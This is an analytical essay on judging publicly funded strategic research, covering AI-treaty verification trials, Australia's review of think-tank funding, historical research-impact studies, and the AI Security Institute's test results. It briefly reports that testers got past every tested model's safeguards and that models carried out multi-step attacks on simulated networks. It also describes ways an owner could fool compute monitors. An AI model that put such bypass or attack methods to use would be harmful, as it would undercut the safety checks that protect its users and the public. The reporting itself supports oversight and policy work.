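Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. From the mid-1960s the agency paid Mathematica, a consultancy in Princeton, to study negotiation and inspection using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The researchers included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

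Aumann and Maschler studied bargaining between sides that know different things. Suppose the United States has secretly learned to detect very small tests. If it protests about one, it may stop the next, but it also reveals to the Soviet Union how good its instruments are. If it says nothing, it keeps the secret but gets no benefit from it. They worked out how far a player in a long series of such encounters should act on private knowledge, given that every action reveals some of it.

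It is hard to trace any treaty clause to this work, although later analysts used related models of inspection in designing nuclear safeguards. The work contributed mainly to theory. Economists now use such models to study bargaining, insurance and auctions, and Harsanyi, Selten and Aumann all later won the Nobel prize in economics. A reviewer should credit the agency with giving the theorists a good problem and time to work on it, but most of them would have produced important theory anyway. The contracts were probably a bargain as basic science, despite having few identifiable results for arms control. An agency that wants to be judged on basic science should set that objective at the start.

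### What an AI agreement would have to check

A treaty on AI might say that nobody may train a model above a certain size until it has passed agreed tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job of checking such a rule into four questions:

- Did the owner train and run the declared models in the way it claims?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as acceptable results on a test for help with biological weapons?
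- Has the owner accounted for everything its known data centres are doing?
- Are there any hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) addresses similar questions about where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of model tests are authentic.

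Computing is the easiest of these to monitor, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Model properties are much harder to monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this difficulty with the verification of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector, because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. The paper argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This is still broadly true of what a model can do, since a test can miss an ability that someone later draws out. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified rule may limit the wrong thing.

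Methods differ widely in how ready they are. The table combines assessments from Baker and colleagues with those from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and count chips | Usable now, but needs many people and cannot be continuous |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report or reveal violations | Usable soon; depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
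| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites | In use, but the evidence is hard to share |
| Power sensors | Devices outside the chips show what kind of work they are doing | Laboratory trials |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips or in and out of the site | Designs and early prototypes |
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy log of its own work | Some features common, but not yet secure against a hostile state |

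The verification methods that are ready rely mostly on people, as nuclear inspections did. Automatic methods could monitor continuously and reveal less about the owner's business, but a determined state could probably evade them today.

### What the trials have shown

One of the best tests so far used a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a processor used for AI, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He built a statistical model of the current during the permitted activities, which were idling and running a finished AI model. The system raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. The model was built without examples of forbidden training, so the system did not depend on guessing how a cheat would hide it.

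On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted work. The system caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. Older methods looked for signs of training itself, and one caught only 43 per cent of cases when the operator diluted the training with other work. Kimpson did not test his method against dilution, so his better result does not show that it would work there.

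Kimpson did test what happens if the owner cheats while the inspector is recording the permitted activities. The inspector uses some of those recordings to set how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. Adding about 90 seconds of training to some 28 minutes of these recordings completely hid one form of secret training. The inspector had no sign of the fault, because the system stayed quiet on permitted work and still caught ordinary training run openly as a check. Kimpson concludes that the inspector must control the recording and test the system with examples that closely resemble the hidden work. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they compare a warhead with a reference warhead and must be sure that the reference is real.

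The other difficulty is the number of chips. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. They would presumably watch groups of chips and ignore isolated alarms, but Kimpson tested neither approach. He used one small model on one chip, and the false alarm rate is uncertain because the trial was short.

Network taps would deal with confidentiality more directly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which devices on every cable into and out of a data centre calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector keeps the codes while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspector picks records at random, and the owner must submit the originals to a secure facility, which checks them and releases only an agreed answer. *A system overview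 for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such a facility could repeat some of the calculations to see whether the results match. If one record in 100 were false and the check always detected false records, an inspector who drew 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

That depends on tapping every cable and on preventing the owner from hiding messages in the signal, for example in the timing of the data. It also covers only known data centres. An undeclared one is the closest equivalent to a muffled bomb test, and sensors on declared chips would not find it.

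Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that may come closer to real conditions. Lucid, which sells this technology, is fitting equipment to 16 Nvidia chips at a government-funded research institute that it does not name. Over 18 months the institute will plan and direct attacks on the system without telling Lucid the plan beforehand, and will publish the results, good or bad, under rules agreed in advance. Lucid says the system will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Even so, separating the builder from the attacker is the right design, and a public funder could require it for every grant.

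### Who pays for it

Very little money goes to this work. Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that total spending on technical research into verifying international AI agreements had been less than £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million. He counted about 15 full-time engineers worldwide. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that does this research, and he says openly that he is arguing for his own business. He has a reason to understate the field's size, but he is also well placed to know who is in it. For comparison, the seismology in Vela cost about $20 million a year in the 1960s, or something like $200 million in today's money.

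Public bodies do fund related research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Part of the money pays for work on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, which could one day help to verify what a model can do. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for AI agents that can negotiate and check things securely. The funding website Granted lists that programme at £50 million. Together the two programmes come to £109 million, about seven times Milton's upper estimate for the whole field, but counting all of it as treaty verification would badly overstate what governments spend on that work.

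The AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a similar position. *The Alignment Project*, which it runs, has offered up to £1 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend, which is a different problem from verification. Milton wants AISI to start a verification team and suggests that a £10 million project would put Britain at the front of the field. In the United States, the National Science Foundation is working with DARPA on AI Forge, which aims to make AI more reliable and secure in high-stakes use. That research could help treaty inspectors, though this is not its stated purpose.

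Much of the specialised work seems to rely on funding and equipment from outside government. Amodo, a small company, provided the chip and sensor for Kimpson's trial, and MATS, a research training programme, supported him. His acknowledgements mention no government grant. Amodo also builds prototypes and urges ministers to fund the field, so a ministry needs advice from someone who does not depend on the company.

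### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Any case for spending more depends partly on whether the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, will negotiate. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, in which they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to meet again in November. Neither quoted passage sets a limit on AI that would need verification.

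*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, in Mint, reported Scott Bessent's aims for the next talks, in Shenzhen. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Sharing testing practice is the aim most relevant to verification, because two governments that measure models differently could not agree on a limit. Bessent also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

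Even the incident channel needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and hire technical staff to handle the reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations would allow.

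So far, the public results are a conversation, an agreed channel and a list of aims. These are too little to show that demand for verification is coming, but a government that waits for a treaty draft before funding verification research will be starting late.

### Paying before the talks

Supporters of early funding can point to how long instruments take to develop. Vela began in 1959, and the seismic network that could detect very small tests around the world came decades later. AI hardware adds a deadline, because designers have to build security features into a chip before it is made. Baker and colleagues warn that governments might have to replace insecure chips altogether. Political opportunities can also come suddenly. The 1963 treaty took less than two weeks to negotiate in Moscow, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the negotiators could use only the methods they already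 had.

In a July 2026 letter quoted by Milton, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also asked the American government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of AI development. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) likewise argued that cooperation between the United States and China would not happen by itself and that diplomacy should begin at once.

The nuclear record also supports the sceptics. In 1963 negotiators had to choose between three inspections and seven, and research could not settle that choice. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty backed by far better monitoring. If Washington and Beijing each think they can win the race, a better power sensor will not persuade them to stop. Research can even give opponents reasons to refuse, as the muffled test did, and a treaty built around today's data centres may soon be out of date. Sytsma (2026),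 in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that the cost of copying an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so controls delay its spread only for a limited time. A system for monitoring thousands of chips would be of little use against someone who needs only a few dozen.

The sceptics are probably right that politics is the larger obstacle today. But their argument is much stronger against installing expensive equipment in every data centre than against spending £10 million on building prototypes and trying to defeat them. The research could improve later decisions even if no treaty is signed. For example, finding out early that a method cannot work would stop a government from basing its negotiating position on it.

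Some verification methods would also be useful already, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and needs to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections and other checks that could strengthen those controls now and give governments practice for a wider agreement. That experience would only partly carry over, because an exporter can refuse to sell to a buyer who blocks inspections, whereas a treaty would have to open American data centres to inspection as well. China may also distrust tools it first encountered in American export controls, so it would help to do some of the development in a third country or jointly.

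A finance ministry could therefore approve this research in stages. Early funding should go to methods that take years to develop or that have another use, such as protecting data centres from theft or letting customers confirm which model they are paying for. Spending on large installations can wait until governments have agreed what they want to limit. Each early contract should also pay an independent team to find the easiest way to cheat and to estimate how much money and time it would take and how many people would have to keep quiet. In 1959, RAND's physicists had a good idea of the easiest way to cheat on a test ban, but diplomats had to argue over the ban without a reliable estimate of what cheating would require.

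## Reviewing a whole funding programme

A ministry that funds strategic research usually pays for dozens of studies, and it cannot trace each one to a decision the way historians have tried to do with RAND's air-base report. Judging the programme by a few selected studies is likely to mislead the ministry, because a small number of studies tend to produce most of the benefit.

Suppose a ministry pays for 50 studies at £1 million each. Forty-seven change nothing, two each improve a purchase by £5 million, and one prevents a mistake that would have cost £100 million. The programme costs £50 million and returns £110 million, although 94 per cent of its studies change nothing. A reviewer who drew ten studies at random would miss the large success four times out of five, and would then probably recommend closing the programme.

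Reviewers therefore try to judge the portfolio, meaning all the studies together. But the manager of a bad programme can use the same arithmetic as a defence, by promising that the next report will pay for all the others. A review has to show where the benefits came from, or give good reasons to expect some. A thorough one has six steps:

1. List every grant and contract, with the recipient, the sum and the purpose.
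2. Establish what the ministry wanted from the money.
3. Ask independent experts to read a sample of the work and grade it.
4. Find out which officials used the work, and for what.
5. Estimate what universities, foundations or the ministry's own staff would have produced anyway.
6. Decide whether to continue the programme, change it or stop it.

### What Australia was paying for

In February 2024 the head of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign ministry, to review what the government spent on outside advice about national security. He was required to take stock of the spending, evaluate it, including its value for money, and make recommendations. *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese, 2024) covered research, events and training for officials but not technical research and development,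 so it would have included a grant to study AI and deterrence but probably not a laboratory test of an AI model.

Before Varghese's review, the government had no complete list of these payments. His staff found that between 2019 and 2023 its departments and agencies had spent about A$199 million, or A$40 million a year, on 622 agreements with 175 organisations. Half the money came from the Department of Defence. The 4 per cent of agreements worth more than A$1 million accounted for 53 per cent of the money, and seven organisations received almost two-thirds of the total.

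| Organisation | Operating funding (A$ million) | Grants and fees (A$ million) | Total (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security College | 7.3 | 30.7 | 38.0 |
| Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| RAND Australia | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Lowy Institute | 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| United States Studies Centre | 7.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Australian American Leadership Dialogue | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
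| Perth USAsia Centre | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.7 |

Operating funding pays for salaries and rent, whereas grants and fees pay for an agreed piece of work. The government had awarded all the operating funding without competition. The largest recipient was ASPI, which the government set up in 2001 and still owns, although its charter requires it to be independent and non-partisan.

Varghese did not publish the list of agreements, because some details were classified or commercially sensitive, and this made his arithmetic harder to check. He gives the average received by the 167 organisations outside the top eight as A$362,445, but his totals imply about A$431,000. The error is harmless, but a reader with the full list could have looked for others.

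### A mixed verdict

The government had never told the think tanks what it wanted from them as a group, so Varghese had no agreed aims to judge them against. He proposed three: to broaden the options that officials consider, to improve public debate and to train more analysts.

Varghese consulted 43 organisations, from intelligence agencies to universities, and politicians including the prime minister and the leader of the opposition. He also received 20 written submissions. The people he consulted generally praised the think tanks' conferences and training courses. They were less satisfied with the research, which had received the most money. Some said they knew what an institute would conclude on any subject before they opened the report. Varghese agreed that the quality was inconsistent and that too few researchers were producing the best work.

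Varghese's evidence that officials used the research consists of examples. An ASPI report on Solomon Islands in June 2003 was widely seen as the source of the idea for the Australian-led mission to restore order there. The Perth USAsia Centre's work on critical minerals informed policy, and RAND Australia contributed to a review of the navy's surface ships. The case for the Australian American Leadership Dialogue was weaker. It received A$8 million to hold private meetings between Australian and American leaders, and its reports to the Department of Defence contained no policy recommendations. Attendees found the meetings valuable, but Varghese could not see clearly what policy benefit the government had gained.

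The third step is the weakest part of the review. Varghese counted agreements, held meetings and read submissions, but he does not describe having independent experts grade a sample of reports. Officials may call good research unhelpful because it criticises them, and institutes can ask their friends to write in support. Varghese suspected that ASPI had encouraged many of the favourable submissions about itself. He could have drawn 60 agreements at random and, for each one, paid two outsiders A$1,000 each to assess the work without knowing who had done it. That would have cost A$120,000, or 0.06 per cent of the spending under review. The sample would have shown the usual standard of the work, but he would still have needed to search government decisions for rare large successes.

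Varghese also had ties to most of the bodies he was reviewing. He had spoken at or written for several of them, advised the National Security College, and reviewed two of the centres in 2017. He declared these ties and argued that they helped him understand the field. He was probably right, since few people in a country of Australia's size know the subject and have no such connections. These ties are another reason to want blind grading by people from abroad.

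The reviewer had better evidence about whether other funding could replace public money. The Lowy Institute gets slightly more than half its income from governments, even though a wealthy family supports it. RAND Australia was operating at a loss. Earlier governments had given think tanks start-up money, expecting companies and donors to take over, but this had failed. So the institutes seem to depend on public money, although university academics might have written some of the individual studies anyway.

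The Department of Defence could cheaply test whether its grants fund research that would have been done anyway. According to its *2026 Strategic Policy Grants Program announcement* (2026), 199 applicants sought A$66.5 million from its annual scheme for research projects, and 15 succeeded. In two years, officials could look up how many of the other 184 projects had been published without the grant.

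### Fourteen recommendations

Varghese concluded that the system was "not broken" and did not urgently need more money. He wanted the government to spend the same A$40 million a year more deliberately, with shared priorities, more competition and fewer, larger grants. His main proposal was a five-year cycle for operating funding, beginning in 2027-28. Departments would evaluate each recipient in the third year (2029-30 in the first cycle), and the government would hold an open tender in the fourth (2030-31), so that institutes would know whether they would be funded again before their current funding ended.

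Varghese argued that regular evaluation improves think tanks. The National Security College and the United States Studies Centre had improved after reviews, while ASPI had not been reviewed since 2007. But he also credited much of the United States Studies Centre's revival to its energetic new head, so the reviews may explain only part of the improvement.

The third year is also early to look for large benefits. If the ministry in the earlier example paid for ten studies a year, and each had a one in 50 chance of being a large success, an evaluator who looked after three years would have a more than even chance of finding none. At that stage, an evaluator can sensibly check whether the work is good and whether officials are reading it.

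The report and the government's reply came out together on 19 December 2024. The Australian Government (2024) agreed to eight recommendations in full and three in principle, and "noted" the other three.

| Recommendation | Reply | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use common principles for funding decisions | Agreed | The government has published them |
| 2. Set research priorities every year | Agreed | The first set came out in June 2026 |
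| 3. Extend the funding of four institutes to June 2027 | Noted | The government left this to its budget process |
| 4. Adopt the five-year cycle | Noted | The Department of Defence opened a five-year competition in September 2026 |
| 5. Let departments go on commissioning their own work | Agreed | Published guidance confirms this |
| 6. Keep a central list of funding | Agreed | Any list is internal, so outsiders cannot check it |
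| 7. Give each department a single office for this work | Agreed | Department heads decide the details |
| 8. Sponsor security clearances for outside experts | In principle | Departments may choose to do so |
| 9. Exchange more staff with institutes | Agreed | The new Defence grants can pay for exchanges |
| 10. Require good governance and government observers on boards | In principle | The new Defence grants require observers |
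| 11. Reform ASPI's council | In principle | The government promised to amend ASPI's constitution |
| 12. Support tax-deductible gifts to ASPI | Noted | The government told ASPI to apply in the usual way |
| 13. Stop funding ASPI's Washington office | Agreed | The grant was due to end in mid-2025 |
| 14. Make the Leadership Dialogue's next grant depend on American and private money | Agreed | The decision falls in 2027-28 |

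The government's later actions did not closely follow its formal replies. It only noted the proposal for a five-year cycle, but has done more on it than on any of the others. It accepted the proposal for a central list in full, saying that departments would find "the most efficient way to meet this need" and pointing out that they already published data on grants.

The Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program grants now open* (2026) announced the competition on 4 September and valued it at A$59 million. The grant page, *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program*, gives A$58.3 million for 2027-28 to 2031-32 and sets no maximum for a single grant, so one institute could in theory win all the funding. Applications closed on 30 September after an extension, and by late November the department had named no winners on the page.

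The new sum is close to the A$56 million in operating funding that Varghese counted for 2019 to 2023. Prices have risen since then, so the institutes are probably competing for less in real terms, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same bodies.

The burden on applicants has not clearly fallen either. Varghese complained that the department's annual scheme had funded only 6.7 per cent of applications in 2023 and 16.8 per cent in 2024. In 2026 the rate was 7.5 per cent. If each failed application took ten days' work at A$1,000 a day, the 184 unsuccessful applications cost A$1.84 million. If each successful applicant received the average amount requested, the grants totalled about A$5 million. Varghese recommended short initial pitches, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Principles-based framework for strategic policy work* adopts the idea. But applicants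 for the new five-year grants had to submit a full application, with a budget and supporting documents, at the outset.

### Whether funded think tanks can stay independent

ASPI's director, Justin Bassi, attacked the review on the day it came out. He told Vinales and Greene (2024, *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line*) that having government officials on an institute's council was "a clear interference" in its decisions. The opposition's spokesmen on home affairs and defence said the changes would neuter ASPI. A Greens senator was also worried about government observers on councils, but thought the field had too much undisclosed funding. The dispute was sharper because China had listed public money for "anti-China" think tanks among its grievances against Australia.

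ASPI also worried that ministers and officials would approve or reject its research topics, which *Varghese review will undermine think tank independence*, an article in its online magazine The Strategist, called "command-and-control". According to Capital Brief's *Labor wants permanent say on ASPI board appointments*, Bassi also thought that institutes that gave frank advice could lose their funding once it was put out to tender.

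Before the report came out, Michael Shoebridge, a former ASPI analyst whose present think tank takes no government money, argued more generally in *PM's secret think tank review* (2024) that officials prefer to commission answers to questions they have chosen. He wrote that this teaches researchers to please the customer, and he thought only reliable funding for whole institutes would produce advice that made ministers uncomfortable. Lee similarly argued in *Why governments should fund think tanks that make life difficult for them* that think tanks improve policy by criticising the government that funds them.

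Varghese agreed with much of this. He wrote that governments must put up with uncomfortable contributions, and called it "dangerous" to close a think tank because ministers disliked its opinions. He criticised a previous government for ending its support for China Matters, another institute. He also criticised ASPI's previous director for writing partisan newspaper articles that were not based on ASPI's research, but said this was no reason to cut its funding. The defence minister had appointed ASPI's whole council. Varghese's plan would have reduced the minister's control by letting the opposition leader choose two of the eight members and the council itself choose up to three.

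The observers look less threatening in practice than Bassi suggested. The National Security College and the two university centres already had government representatives on their boards, and Varghese reports that most organisations with this arrangement found it useful. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* explains that observers advise on government priorities when the board asks, and have no duty to participate. Directors may still speak less freely in front of an official from the department that funds their organisation.

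The five priorities in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2026-27 priorities for government funding of strategic policy research* are so broad that almost any security research would fit them. One is "a stable and prosperous Indo-Pacific". Another covers the economy and includes "critical and emerging technology", but does not name AI. The department says it does not intend the priorities to be criteria for funding, but the Department of Defence has made them a condition of its new grants. Most of an institute's normal work must serve the priorities, seen "through a Defence lens", and Defence officials will approve its work plan every year. An institute that wanted to spend a year investigating the failures of a Defence project would need those officials to approve that plan.

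The defence minister also makes the final choice of winners, after hearing officials' recommendations. Open tendering is an improvement on the old system, under which a minister could renew or end a grant without competition. A five-year grant also lasts beyond at least one election, since Australia holds one at least every three years. But outsiders can't tell whether an applicant lost because its application was poor or because its reports had annoyed the government. The government could solve much of this problem by publishing the officials' ranking and requiring the minister to give reasons for departing from it.

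The government has kept more influence over ASPI's leadership than Varghese proposed. He wanted the council alone to appoint the director, but the government required it to do so "in consultation with" the defence minister. Bassi has since left, and The Nightly's *Security think tank ASPI in search of new head after director leaves* reported that the minister would probably make the final decision on his successor. This gives the critics some support. But those who said the purpose was to "Kill ASPI", as Strategic Analysis Australia's *Varghese review will kill off fair, open policy debate* did, went too far, because ASPI may compete for the new money and Varghese had recommended extending its grant until the competition.

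An endowment would protect an institute better, since a minister cannot withdraw money already handed over. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, began with A$35 million, mostly from governments, and now runs independently of them. Varghese calculated that A$40 million would yield about A$3 million a year. But he assumed a return of 5 per cent above inflation and counted all of it as income to spend, including the part needed to offset inflation. An endowment that kept its real value could spend about A$2 million a year. Matching ASPI's A$5 million of annual operating funding would therefore take about A$100 million. The government would also have little power to stop an endowed institute that did bad work.

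In *What are think tanks for?*, a podcast recorded on 30 October 2026, Lim asked whether governments can seek more challenge to their policies while giving more direction on what to research. They can if they attach that direction to project grants and not to operating money. Australia has so far mistakenly attached it to operating money.

### How far back to look

Varghese's terms of reference limited his assessment of performance to five years, though they let him consider older material. That exception mattered because ASPI's report on Solomon Islands, his clearest example of a study that prepared the way for a decision, was more than 20 years old. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation had shown in the 1960s how much the choice of period can affect an assessment of research.

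In the mid-1960s the Pentagon wanted to know whether its spending on science and technology had produced better weapons. For Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers took 20 systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, and traced the advances that had made them possible, generally going back no further than 1945. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson published the main results in the journal Science in 1967. The teams found about 710 important advances, of which 91 per cent were in technology and 9 per cent in science. Only two (0.3 per cent) came from research without a practical aim. The Pentagon could conclude that it benefited most from research aimed at a known military need.

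The National Science Foundation mainly funds basic research, so it had good reason to dislike this result. It paid researchers at an institute in Chicago for a rival study, Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES), published in 1968. TRACES examined five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the videotape recorder, magnetic ferrites and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. It followed their history back 50 years or more where necessary. Of the 341 key events it identified, about 70 per cent were basic research, 20 per cent research with a practical aim and 10 per cent development.

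The dates in TRACES show how much the measured share of basic research depended on the period studied. Basic research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 per cent of it was complete ten years before. A study of only the last ten years would have kept about 24 of some 239 basic research events. Most of the 100 or so events that were not basic research probably fell within that decade, so the share of basic research would have dropped from 70 per cent to perhaps 20 or 25 per cent. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that modern weapons depended on older physics that their count left out.

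The studies also differed in the cases they chose. The Pentagon chose weapons, for which engineers had solved thousands of practical problems, while the foundation's researchers chose innovations with a strong scientific history. Each study suited the agency that paid for it. Neither followed a set of research projects forwards to see how many had led nowhere, so neither could show what a typical grant achieved.

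A reviewer of strategic research should therefore fix the period before seeing the results, and choose one that suits the work. Five years is long enough for a study meant to inform next year's purchase. It is too short for training analysts or building expertise on China, and a reviewer who used it would always favour quick commissions. A simple check is to try two periods, such as five and 20 years, and the reviewer should report if the verdict changes.

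### Programmes that governments stopped

The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative paid university researchers to study the social and political causes of conflict. Defence Secretary Robert Gates started it in 2008, and it typically spent around $20 million a year. The Pentagon later asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to evaluate it. The Academies' committee drew on grant records and the views of researchers and officials, and published a broadly favourable report in 2020. The committee found useful work and did not recommend closing the programme, but it recommended improvements in management, record-keeping and how findings reached the officials who might use them.

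In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was ending its social science research. It cancelled 91 studies, including Minerva grants, on subjects such as migration, climate change and social trends, and said this would save more than $30 million in the first year. It did not claim in the announcement that the studies were bad. Its new leaders thought the subjects were not the Pentagon's business. Governments are entitled to make that judgement about a programme's aims, whereas the Academies' evaluation had mostly assessed how well the programme pursued them.

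Even so, the Pentagon could have saved money more sensibly by judging each study separately instead of cancelling them all on the same day. The decision to stop a study should depend on the cost of finishing it, not on the money already spent. Suppose a three-year study costs $1.5 million and has one year left. Stopping it saves $500,000 but gives up the whole report, so the Pentagon should finish it if the report would be worth more than $500,000. If the same study had just started, the report would have to be worth nearly $1.5 million to justify continuing.

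In 1995, amid a dispute about savings, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. The office produced about 750 reports, and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's budget and put the saving at about $22 million a year. Critics added that the reports often came too late for a vote, and that other agencies or the National Academies could do the same work.

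Defenders of the office claimed much larger savings. They credited its advice on new computers for the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million, enough to fund the office for almost 17 years at its final budget. Some also credited its doubts about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body set up to finance substitutes for oil, with helping to save about $60 billion. The second claim is much less convincing, because oil had been getting cheaper for several years by the time Congress abolished the corporation in 1986, and the Reagan administration had never liked it. The office may have hastened the abolition or given members of Congress a respectable reason to vote for it, but it cannot take credit for the whole $60 billion.

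The computer saving is more plausible because the advice concerned a particular purchase. Even if the agency would have saved nine-tenths of the $368 million anyway, the remaining tenth would have covered about 20 months of the office's costs.

Congress's long-run saving was also smaller than $22 million a year, because its audit office began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. In the years between, members had lost an adviser that answered to both parties, though few seem to have missed it enough to fund its return. The closed office's balanced board had not protected it. ASPI's new council, which would include nominees of both the government and the opposition, may not protect ASPI either, because the parties can share control of an institute and still disagree about whether to fund it.

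## Checking what government studies of AI have changed

The Office of Technology Assessment had 23 years to influence American laws. AISI began testing models only in November 2023, and CAISI is about the same age. Nobody can yet judge the long-term effects of either, but both have published enough for a reviewer to ask what has changed as a result.

A testing body can publish a finding, which may lead a developer to change a model or a government to change a decision, and that change may prevent harm. Taxpayers are ultimately paying to prevent harm, but publication is by far the easiest result to prove, so testing bodies and their ministers tend to talk about reports.

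### What AISI's tests found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public account. It brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI usually set each model the same task ten times.

For biology, AISI used a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent, and the best models of 2025 scored roughly 61 per cent. In a more practical study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. Because this figure compares odds rather than success rates, a success rate of 20 per cent in the internet group would correspond to about 54 per cent in the other group. The study compared only what people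 wrote, not what they could do in a laboratory.

AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, although some had become much harder to break. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours in one model generation.

The change is clearest in the cyber tests. In early 2024 models completed just over 10 per cent of the tasks AISI considers suitable for an apprentice, and by 2025 they completed about half. These tasks are short puzzles that test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to carry out many steps in order. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.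 A second simulation, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial equipment.

The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
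| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Did not finish |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the gap between three and six may be luck. Luck less easily explains why no model finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

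### Results that arrived late or not at all

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It measures the length of each cyber task by the time a human expert would need, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure it published in December. By February its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which it published in May. By then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend too.

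The difference is large enough to change a company's plans. Over two years, a length that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. AISI did not mislead anyone, because it had presented eight months as an upper limit on the doubling time and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. But a company that planned its defences from the published figure between February and May was using one that AISI had already replaced.

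The newer figure was also uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and once Mythos Preview completed all six every time, the test could not measure how much further its abilities went.

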